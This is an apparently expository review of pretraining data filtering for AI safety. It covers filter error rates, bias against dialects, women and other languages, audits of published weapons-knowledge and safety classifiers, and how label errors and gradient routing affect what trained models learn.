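| Rule | Errors | Missed targets | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Independent | 25 | 96,525 | 9.4% |
| Either | Coincide | 500 | 49,500 | 16.1% |
| Both | Independent | 975 | 2,475 | 78.5% |
| Both | Coincide | 500 | 49,500 | 16.1% |

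If two filters make independent errors, flagging a document when either filter flags it nearly eliminates misses, while flagging it only when both do nearly eliminates false flags. Neither rule improves on a single filter if the two filters make the same errors.

Real tests usually fall between these extremes. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data on patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90.1%. If the two tests' errors had been independent, the either rule would have had 99% sensitivity and 81.1% specificity. Instead, sensitivity stayed at 90%, because the second test missed the same one cancer as the first, and specificity fell only to 86.4%. The sensitivity figure is very uncertain because the data include only ten cancers, but the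 specificity figure comes from 1,299 patients without cancer and clearly differs from what independence predicts.

Two text filters could easily have dependent errors, since they may share training data or react to the same words. Measuring the dependence requires documents whose true class is known, but most comparisons of filters report only how often the flags agree. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared three toxicity classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One classifier, trained with the FastText library, flagged 2,649 sentences, and another, profanity-check, flagged 2,155. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Removing every sentence flagged by either classifier would therefore remove about 3,860 sentences, while removing only those flagged by both would remove about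 950. The classifiers may make different errors, or they may target different kinds of content.

### Dialect

The oldest evidence that error rates differ between kinds of text concerns African American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. One classifier marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The other wrongly marked 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% in White-aligned English. If African American English made up 10% of inoffensive tweets, removing tweets at the first classifier's error rates would reduce that share to 6.2%.

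The crowdworkers' labels were part of the problem. When the researchers told a new set of workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the share of ratings calling tweets in African American English offensive to someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. A classifier that copies an unfair label is counted as correct when it is scored against these labels, so the measured gap in false positives may be smaller than the real one.

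*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) found a similar pattern in C4, a widely used training corpus. C4's developers had dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. This removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed pages were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

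Newer filters use models instead of word lists, and most still seem to favour White-aligned English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 model-based filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web pages in African American English and White-aligned English. Thirteen gave African American English lower average scores, which makes its removal more likely. The study compared average scores, not removals at a working threshold, so it doesn't show how much text each filter would remove. Choosing a different threshold may not help. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a single toxicity model and found a higher false-positive rate for African American English at every threshold except the extremes.

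The dialect labels behind the web-page results also contain errors, which weakens those results. Both C4 and the 16-filter comparison relied on a dialect classifier built from tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check its labels on a sample of C4 pages. They found features of African American English in 44.7% of the pages that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be in that dialect, but in only 23% of those it rated 90% or more. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and artists' names.

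The filter comparison used pages with a probability of at least 80%, so its African American English group may contain a lot of junk that a quality filter should remove. This could widen the gap between dialects, whereas random mislabelling would shrink it. The tweet results are more reliable because Sap and colleagues also tested their classifiers on tweets from people who had reported their own race. Tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled "offensive".

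### Gender and origin

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied whose names filters remove. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, identified the people mentioned, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They call people "post-colonial" if they come from formerly colonised countries or belong to minorities such as African Americans. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed.

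| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (mostly sexual) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
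| Quality filter, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText as model | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Four of the five toxicity filters removed women's names more often than men's of the same origin, in one case at about four times the rate. The difference was negligible for the fifth, Perspective. But these filters removed so little that women's share of the mentions barely changed, from 21.5% before filtering to 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, the harshest of the five. The OpenWebText quality filter had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, raising women's share to 24.7%.

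These are removal rates, with no reference standard for which removals were mistakes, so they don't establish that the filters make more mistakes about women. The most common occupation among the Western women whose names the toxicity filters removed was pornographic actor, which suggests that some of the gap comes from what the pages contained.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), added human judgement. It tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba, flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. The HateBase list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often than those mentioning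 cisgender people (3.5% and 5.7%) because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

Those percentages are much higher than removal rates on ordinary web text would be, because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. In such a sample, one filter's percentage for a group can be high simply because the other three rarely flag sentences about that group. The comparison between groups is suggestive, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much text about transgender people a filter would remove from a corpus.

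Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. That figure alone doesn't show bias against any group, since 85% of flags in the running example are wrong even with equal error rates. The sample also deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5% doesn't give the filters' precision on a whole corpus.

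### Language

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guardrails. They used pairs of sentences that share a slur or a swear word but differ in whether they attack anyone, and measured how well each system ranked the harmful sentences above the harmless ones. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

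A filter that performs at chance flags harmful and harmless text at the same rate, so sensitivity equals 1 − specificity. The two terms then cancel in the removal formula, so the developer loses text in that language while the harmful share of the remaining text stays at the original prevalence. Ordinary web pages are easier to sort than these pairs, so a filter would probably do better on a real corpus than the Arabic and Hindi results imply.

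Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if researchers report only false positives. A system that recognises very little in a language will rarely flag any text in it, so the corpus keeps nearly all of that language's text, both harmless and harmful.

Filters can catch harmful text in other languages at least as well as in English. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service caught 88.6% of harmful text in English and at least that share in every Ukrainian and mixed-language group. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless original Ukrainian text and 1.3% of harmless English text, but the confidence intervals overlap. Even if the difference is real, it would reduce Ukrainian from 10% of the harmless text to only 9.7%. However, Ukrainian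 has far more written material than many languages, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods that work in English routinely do worse in languages with little data.

### Quality filters

Developers usually also filter for quality, with classifiers that favour pages resembling some trusted source. These filters change how much harmful text the mixture contains, even though they aren't meant to find it.

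Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many sentences flagged by toxicity filters survived two quality filters. The filter modelled on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, so the flagged share of the corpus rose by about a quarter. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones, which raised the flagged share by at least 6%. Both filters removed flagged text less often than other text, so they did worse as safety filters than removing sentences at random would have.

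Quality filters also change the balance of subjects. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and measured the proportions in the data that a quality filter kept. It then built a second corpus with the same proportions but with pages chosen at random within each category. Models trained on this corpus recovered 84% of the filter's average improvement on tests, so most of the improvement came from changing the mixture. Matching proportions worked poorly for another filter, DCLM-fasttext, whose choice of pages within each category mattered more.

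## How accurate are published safety filters on the corpora they filter?

The worked examples so far took a filter's sensitivity and specificity as given. Developers rarely know either figure for the corpus they filter, because measuring them requires carefully labelling a large sample of it. They usually publish a score on a test set instead. A test set tends to have a much higher share of target documents than the corpus does, and its harmless documents are often of a different kind. Three safety filters have enough published detail to estimate how much these differences matter.

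### A keyword list for dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword blocklist from the kind of text they wanted to remove. Their sources were WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to measure weapons-related knowledge, and a collection of biology papers that comes with it. They gave 15,231 of those papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, which extracted technical terms that are rare in ordinary text and then, in a second pass, discarded those unrelated to biological risk. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of the remaining terms.

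The test set held 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 (36%) were targets. The blocklist flagged 98.2% of the targets, and 44.0% of its flags were correct. The paper doesn't state the blocklist's specificity, but it can be calculated from these figures. The blocklist correctly flagged 0.9821 × 10,809 = 10,616 documents. These were 44.02% of its flags, so it flagged 24,116 documents in total, 13,500 of them incorrectly. The test set had 19,521 non-target documents, so the specificity was 1 − 13,500/19,521, or about 31%.

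A filter with that specificity would flag more than two thirds of any corpus. But the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of documents in the main training corpus, so its specificity there must be far higher. The exact value depends on the prevalence of target documents, which nobody has measured. The right-hand column below assumes a prevalence of 0.5% and the same sensitivity as on the test set.

| | Test set | Corpus, per million documents |
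|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 10,809 (36%) | 5,000 (0.5%, assumed) |
| Correct flags | 10,616 | 4,911 |
| False flags | 13,500 | 79,289 |
| All flags | 24,116 | 84,200 |
| Specificity | 31% | 92% |
| Precision | 44% | 6% |

The specificity of 92% hardly depends on the assumed prevalence. It would be 91.6%, the share of the corpus that the blocklist left unflagged, if there were no target documents, and 92.5% if prevalence were 1%. Precision is much less certain because it rises almost in proportion to prevalence, from 1.2% at a prevalence of 0.1% to 11.7% at a prevalence of 1%.

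Some evidence supports the higher figure. To train the second stage of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label 74,865 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it labeled 8,538 of them (11.4%) as targets. If the 74,865 documents were typical of those the blocklist flags, the blocklist's precision on web text is about 11% and the prevalence is about 1%, twice the assumed value. Both estimates may be too high, since the prompt instructed the model to count borderline texts as targets and to lean toward doing the same with technical text about COVID.

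These web documents also account for part of the low specificity on the test set, which included about 7,700 of them. The blocklist had flagged all of them before they entered the test set, so every harmless one counted as a false positive. On the rest of the test set, precision was 58.3%, which implies a specificity of about 47%, still far below 92%.

### Why accuracy depends on the mix of documents

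The remaining gap has a close parallel in medicine called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood sugar is above a cut-off. A slightly inaccurate test will mostly misclassify people close to the cut-off, so its sensitivity and specificity depend on how many of the people tested are close to it. A pregnancy test would look more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or very unlikely to be, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

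Correcting a published result for prevalence, as the precision formula does, is therefore not enough. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic and finds 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. From those figures, a family doctor whose patients have a 10% prevalence of infection would calculate that a positive result is right 78% of the time. A second study, in the general population, finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. With those figures, a positive result is right only half the time at the same prevalence.

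In the blocklist's test set, the harmless documents were mainly general biology papers and rewritten versions of them, which share a lot of vocabulary with the targets. Most harmless web pages are about something else entirely. Suppose the blocklist leaves 47% of harmless biology text unflagged and 95% of other harmless text. If biology makes up 5% of the harmless documents in a corpus, overall specificity is

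0.05 × 0.47 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 92.6%

The 5% and 95% are invented to illustrate how a filter can have a specificity of 47% on one collection and 93% on another, even though it treats any given document the same way in both.

The shift seems to be larger for text filters than for medical tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant link between prevalence and accuracy. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. Without the preselected web documents, 43% of the blocklist's test set were targets. At the top of the review's range, a drop in prevalence from 43% to 0.5% would raise specificity by about 21 points, whereas the blocklist's specificity rose by about 45 points.

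Tests also typically have lower sensitivity where a disease is rarer, and for a safety filter this is the more worrying change. There are reasons to doubt that the blocklist catches 98.2% of targets on the web. Its terms came from the same collection of papers as the test documents. The test set did include papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, but the prompts for the lectures and articles required the model to keep all technical terminology, so the keywords would usually have remained. The web documents were in the test set only because they contained the keywords.

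A real lecture that explains a dangerous method in plain words might contain only one term on the blocklist, or none. If the blocklist's sensitivity on the corpus were 80% and prevalence were still 0.5%, it would miss about 410,000 target documents instead of 37,000.

O'Brien and colleagues write that they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would be too hard, and that their false-positive rates are probably high. They infer that sensitivity is good because models trained on the filtered data score poorly on questions about dangerous biology. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since the scores reflect only the knowledge that the questions test.

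Filters that screen users' messages have the same problem. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, discusses a comparison on real user traffic, where a few percent of messages were harmful. The small guardrail model Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had a precision of 11.4%, compared with 77.7% for Bielik Guard. Harmful text is far more common in the test sets that *Baszta* uses, making up 43.7% of one and all of another, where a false flag is impossible. Filters that flag a lot of text do well on sets like these, so a ranking based on them may not hold on real traffic.

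### What the second stage adds

The first row of the table below shows results for the blocklist alone. In the other rows, the second-stage classifier, ModernBERT, reviews what the blocklist flagged. The figures are for the data used in the final phase of training, which contains more scientific text than the main corpus.

| Filter | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% |
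| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% |

At the lower threshold, which the researchers used for their main results, the classifier cleared almost half of the blocklist's flags. The higher threshold made more difference in the main corpus, cutting removals from 8.42% of documents to 0.94%. The remaining removals were 11% of the blocklist's flags, almost exactly the share that Llama judged to be targets. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

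The two-stage filter removed many documents by mistake at the lower threshold. O'Brien and colleagues print two randomly chosen removed documents from each data source. These include an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news report on oil prices, a programmer's question about protecting compiled code, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that translations confused the classifier because it was trained only on English text. They also judged that most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were likely false positives. A dozen examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that some of the wrongly removed documents had nothing to do with biology.

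A filter that removes whole documents will unavoidably discard some useful text, because a document can easily contain a little of an unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. They concluded that filtering medicine by document wrongly removed about half of the classified set.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with each combination of the blocklist and the two-stage filter, and tested them on WMDP's biology questions in two formats. The multiple-choice test uses 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The cloze test uses 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without presenting the options together. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

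| Main corpus | Final phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Every filter clearly lowered the dangerous-knowledge scores, but the table can't show which combination works best. The filtered models score within three points of one another on both tests, and their ranking differs between the tests. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.6 points.

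The second and third rows differ only in the final phase, where the classifier kept almost half of the documents the blocklist would have removed. The multiple-choice score fell slightly and the cloze score rose slightly. One would expect such small changes if most of the kept documents were harmless, but the final phase supplied only about 9% of the training tokens, so its effect might be small either way.

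Replacing the removed documents with ones that the classifier had cleared kept the share of scientific text steady, but it also raised the share of cleared documents in the final-phase data from 4.4% to about 9.4%. If the classifier was equally accurate on the replacements, the number of wrongly cleared target documents in that data would also have roughly doubled.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a simpler method. It removed text about AI with a keyword filter, which flagged 9.30% of its main corpus, and replaced that text with random documents from the remainder. Random replacement avoids concentrating the text that the filter missed, but it doesn't restore the kinds of harmless text that the filter wrongly removed.

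### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's experiments with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for testing a filter, so they used language models to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A version of the same model built to be helpful without refusing wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

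They tried six classification methods. The one that needed the least compute searched for names on a list of dangerous items, and another used a simple statistical model of word pairs. Two more compared how well an ordinary language model and one specialised in weapons content could predict a document, on the theory that the specialised model would predict harmful text better. The fifth was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The sixth gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules about prohibited content and had it flag documents that broke them.

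Chen and colleagues scored all of these except the list of names, which covers only certain kinds of harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned model at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the fine-tuned model instead and tested whether adding Sonnet or the list of names would improve it.

Adding the list of names did not consistently help. Adding Sonnet as a second step should have made the filter more accurate but made it useless, since the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the WMDP questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

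The slight increase may be noise. In the main result, Chen and colleagues give each accuracy with a margin of 0.4 points, and the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance. If those margins are standard errors, the difference between two models is uncertain by 6% or 7% of those 8.7 points. The failure to reduce dangerous knowledge is harder to dismiss, because the fine-tuned model did reduce it when used alone.

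Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Real training documents may differ from the synthetic ones, and harm may be easier to learn from labelled examples than to define in a prompt. The way they built the test set makes the first explanation plausible. Each synthetic document answers a single exam question, so it is probably either clearly harmful or clearly harmless, whereas real web pages mix subjects and vary in detail. Also, one version of Claude wrote all the harmless documents and another wrote all the harmful ones, so a classifier could have told them apart partly by style.

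The rarity of harmful documents alone would also lower the F1, because it lowers precision. If half the test documents were harmful, a filter with 96% sensitivity and 96% specificity would have an F1 of 0.96. In a corpus where 0.1% of documents are harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 2.3% and an F1 of about 0.05.

The researchers chose the fine-tuned model alone as their filter. At their selected threshold, filtering with it lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities. Chance is 25%, so filtering removed a third of the advantage over guessing: (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

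The filter did not necessarily miss two thirds of the harmful documents. A model may learn a fact from one surviving page as well as from a hundred, and it can sometimes work out an answer from ordinary science. Some of the questions can also be guessed from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that three language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question, and that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. A model with no dangerous knowledge might therefore score above 25%.

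Chen and colleagues also read samples of flagged documents and found that the documents matched the information the researchers wanted to remove. This is some evidence that precision was good on real data, but reading only flagged documents can't show how much the filter missed.

### The SafeLM classifier and its audit

Maini and colleagues tested the safety classifiers for their SafeLM models on held-out web pages from a dataset similar to the one they were filtering, which makes the test more realistic than the previous two. The language model GPT-4o-mini provided the reference labels, scoring pages from 0 to 5. Among pages it scored 3 or higher, the pair of classifiers used for SafeLM also gave 75% a score of at least 3. A single classifier that they released publicly, based on the text model GTE-large, did so for 66%. All but one of the published percentages at this threshold are exact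 fractions of 151, so they probably rest on about 151 harmful pages. With so few pages, the single classifier's true rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 73%.

Maini and colleagues trained larger classifiers like this one with unsafe examples weighted 100 times as heavily as safe ones, which encouraged false alarms.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, later ran the public classifier on a different corpus, Dolma 3. To teach a model good values from the start of its training, they inserted short first-person reflections in which an imagined assistant comments on a document in light of a written set of principles. They added reflections to every document that scored 3 or higher and to a random sample of lower-scoring documents with the same total amount of text.

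The classifier gave 4.7% of documents a score of 3 or higher, including 1.0% that received a 5, the score for severe content. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore a sample of the flagged documents. Of 975 that the classifier had scored as severe, Claude rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign (a score of 0 or 1). Typical mistakes included spam, source code, lists of piracy keywords, website ownership records and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely. The filter therefore marked some cautionary text as severely harmful.

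Lower scores were also unreliable. Claude gave a lower score to 85% of the documents scored 3 and 98% of those scored 4. Some of the 4s may have dropped only to 3, which would still count as harmful, but the published figures don't include that number. Depending on how far the scores fell, Claude would rate between 10% and 38% of all documents at or above the threshold as harmful.

Claude can make mistakes, and part of the disagreement may be about definitions. The scoring guide by Maini and colleagues classes personal information disclosed without consent as severe content. Website ownership records can contain names, addresses and phone numbers, so a score of 5 from a classifier trained on labels from that guide could be justified. The 2.7% is best read as the rate at which two automated systems agreed about severe content. Human labels might give a different figure, but they would have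 to differ greatly from Claude's for the classifier to look precise.

The audit's biggest gap is that it covered only flagged documents. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the other 95.3% of the corpus. In a million documents, the classifier would give about 10,000 a score of 5, and Claude would judge 270 of those severe. The classifier would give another 37,000 a 3 or 4. Claude judged 3 of 1,000 such documents severe, which implies about 111 more, or 381 severe documents among those flagged. If even 0.04% of the remaining 953,000 were severe, the classifier would miss about as many severe documents as it flagged.

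| Share of unflagged documents that are severe | Severe documents missed, per million | Share of severe documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 80% |
| 0.05% | 477 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 953 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 4,765 | 7% |

If one unflagged document in 2,000 were severe, the classifier would have missed more severe documents than it caught. The audit is compatible with every row of this table, and only a sample of unflagged documents could narrow the range. The 66% sensitivity from the earlier test doesn't establish which row is correct, because it comes from a different corpus and covers everything scored 3 or higher, most of which may not be severe.

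The low precision does little harm when the scores are used for adding reflections, because a false positive gives a harmless document an unneeded comment, and the researchers were already adding comments to harmless documents on purpose. But they also used the scores to create a "filtered" comparison model, which did not learn from any document scored 3 or higher. By Claude's labels, between 62% and 90% of the documents withheld from that model were not harmful, and an unknown number of harmful ones stayed in its training data.

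## How much do labelling errors change the trained model?

A filter's error rates determine what goes into the mixture, but developers care about what the model learns from it. To measure this, researchers have trained models on the same corpus with labels of varying quality. Most of these models are small, and the experiments use harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones.

The researchers usually measure a model's knowledge of a subject by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text on that subject. A high loss on medical papers suggests that the model has learned little medicine. Raw losses are hard to interpret, so the researchers convert each one into the amount of computation that a model trained on unfiltered data would need to match it on the same text.

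### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to prevent them from learning medicine without weakening their performance in biology. They chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities on existing tests. They compared removing whole medical documents with removing only medical tokens.

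Removing tokens did less unintended harm to the models' other knowledge. In tests on models of 521 million parameters, each method removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models that knew equally little about medicine, the token-filtered ones predicted biology papers better.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. The model trained without medical tokens did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. If training data grows in proportion to model size, computation grows roughly with the square of the size, so on medical text the two filtered models match unfiltered models of about 330 million and 22 million parameters. The 22 million figure is an extrapolation because it is below the size of the smallest model in the experiment.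 Filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

These results depend on a classifier that disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To find out what a worse one would do, Rathi and Radford added nondifferential errors by flipping labels at random, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r the chance of a flip, then

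error rate = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × r

which here is 0.11 + 0.78r. The factor is less than 1 because some flips correct a label that was wrong. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%.

The first labelling errors weakened the filter's effect the most. The slowdown, which is how many times more computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model needs to match it, followed a power law in the error rate. Going from 11% to 22% errors therefore divides the slowdown by the same factor as going from 22% to 44%, as does any other doubling.

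Part of the reason is how much medical text gets through the filter. If a classifier misses 11% of medical tokens, flipping a tenth of its labels gives the model 70% more medical text. If it already misses 40%, the same flips give the model only 5% more.

Developers who filter for weapons knowledge would want an error rate well below 11%, but the experiment has no data in that range. If the power law held there, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% would help as much as cutting it from 22% to 11%. The 11% is also uncertain, because the reference labels contain errors that Rathi and Radford describe as systematic.

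### Flagging more text to make up for a weak classifier

Rathi and Radford argue that even a bad classifier can filter well if the developer lowers its threshold until it catches nearly all of the target text, then trains a large enough model on what is left. They argue that the filter also removes most of the other text, but a large model can learn ordinary subjects from the remainder.

Suppose that lowering the threshold in the running example raises sensitivity from 90% to 99% and cuts specificity from 95% to 50%. The developer must then collect and filter 1.9 million documents instead of 1 million to keep the same 940,500 harmless ones. The larger corpus contains 19,000 target documents, of which the filter misses 190, less than a fifth of the 1,000 it missed before.

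Among models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering brought the larger ones closer to the desired combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, but it also made models worse on everything. A developer with limited text can't simply make up for this by adding more. Filtering first removes the harmless text most like the target, which for a medical filter is biology.

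The experiment also differed slightly from the claim, because Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier and didn't combine a low threshold with a weak classifier. A weak classifier may have to discard much more than half of the harmless text to reach 99% sensitivity, and one that performs at chance would have to discard 99% of it.

In a separate test, Rathi and Radford used classifiers that really were worse. They trained token classifiers on coarse labels, in which every token took the label of its sentence or document. The filters were only slightly less effective, though they fell further behind as the models grew. When Rathi and Radford trained a large classifier on labels from a much smaller one, the token version was more accurate than the classifier that supplied its labels, but the document version was less accurate. So for filters that work on whole documents,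 a better classifier may not make up for poor training labels.

### Routing flagged text into removable parameters

Another response to missed documents is to change how the model stores what it learns. SGTM, or selective gradient masking, is a variant of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters after each batch of text, using gradients, which are numbers that say how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. As *Beyond Data Filtering* describes it, SGTM works as follows:

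1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject. In the main experiment on language removal, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as the target, SGTM computes all the gradients but sets those of the unreserved parameters to zero, so only the reserved part changes.
3. When the model trains on text that the developer is confident is harmless, SGTM switches the reserved part off, so the model learns to manage without it.
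4. Text without a confident label trains the whole model in the usual way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Target documents that the filter missed fall under the fourth step, so the whole model could learn from them. The hope is that most of this learning happens in the reserved part. Once that part has learned the subject from labelled text, the model should rely on it for similar unlabelled text, which would then mainly change the same parameters. The researchers found some support for this when they measured gradients with all masking turned off. Target text changed the reserved part much more strongly than other text did. The unreserved part changed by similar amounts for both kinds of text, which is less reassuring, although the size of a change doesn't show what the model learned.

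### Removing Spanish

*Beyond Data Filtering* ran its main test of label errors on children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on both languages and tried to remove its ability to model Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set the filter's error rates exactly.

The model's Spanish improved quickly when ordinary filtering missed even a few of the Spanish stories, but much more slowly under SGTM. With 1% of Spanish stories missed, SGTM left the model's Spanish almost as poor as a perfect filter would have, but its English was only as good as the ordinarily filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

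The researchers then varied sensitivity and the false-positive rate together. SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did at nearly every combination where sensitivity was below 100%, and its advantage was greatest when sensitivity was between 40% and 80%. It also left the model worse at English across most of the range, particularly when the labels were good. A developer with an almost perfect filter would therefore gain little from SGTM and lose the most English performance.

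They also trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus known amounts of Spanish, so that they could convert any Spanish loss into an equivalent number of Spanish tokens. When the filter missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the SGTM model had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They divide the second number by the first and call the result leakage, which here is 0.7%. For ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. To match SGTM at 80% sensitivity, ordinary filtering would need a sensitivity of about 99.9%.

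The leakage figure may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model give Spanish words unreasonably low probabilities even if it retains some ability in Spanish, which inflates the loss. Elsewhere the researchers corrected for this by adjusting the model's output probabilities after training, but not when measuring leakage.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but any useful model is far larger. The stories also differ from a real filtering problem in two ways. Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens, so the reserved part had plenty of labelled text to learn from. The missed stories were also like the ones the filter caught, whereas a real filter may miss most of one genre, such as lectures. Whether the reserved part would absorb the lectures depends on how similarly the model represents them and the text the filter caught. *Gradient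 Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which applies the method to reinforcement learning, also distinguishes the systematic blind spots of its monitors from the random label noise of earlier tests.

### Biology in Wikipedia and other rarer subjects

A second experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* used real labels. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the tokens as biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

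The table gives each method's compute penalty, the share of that method's computation that an unfiltered model could do without and still predict the text equally well. A high penalty is desirable on biology text but not on other text.

| Subject of the text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
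| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

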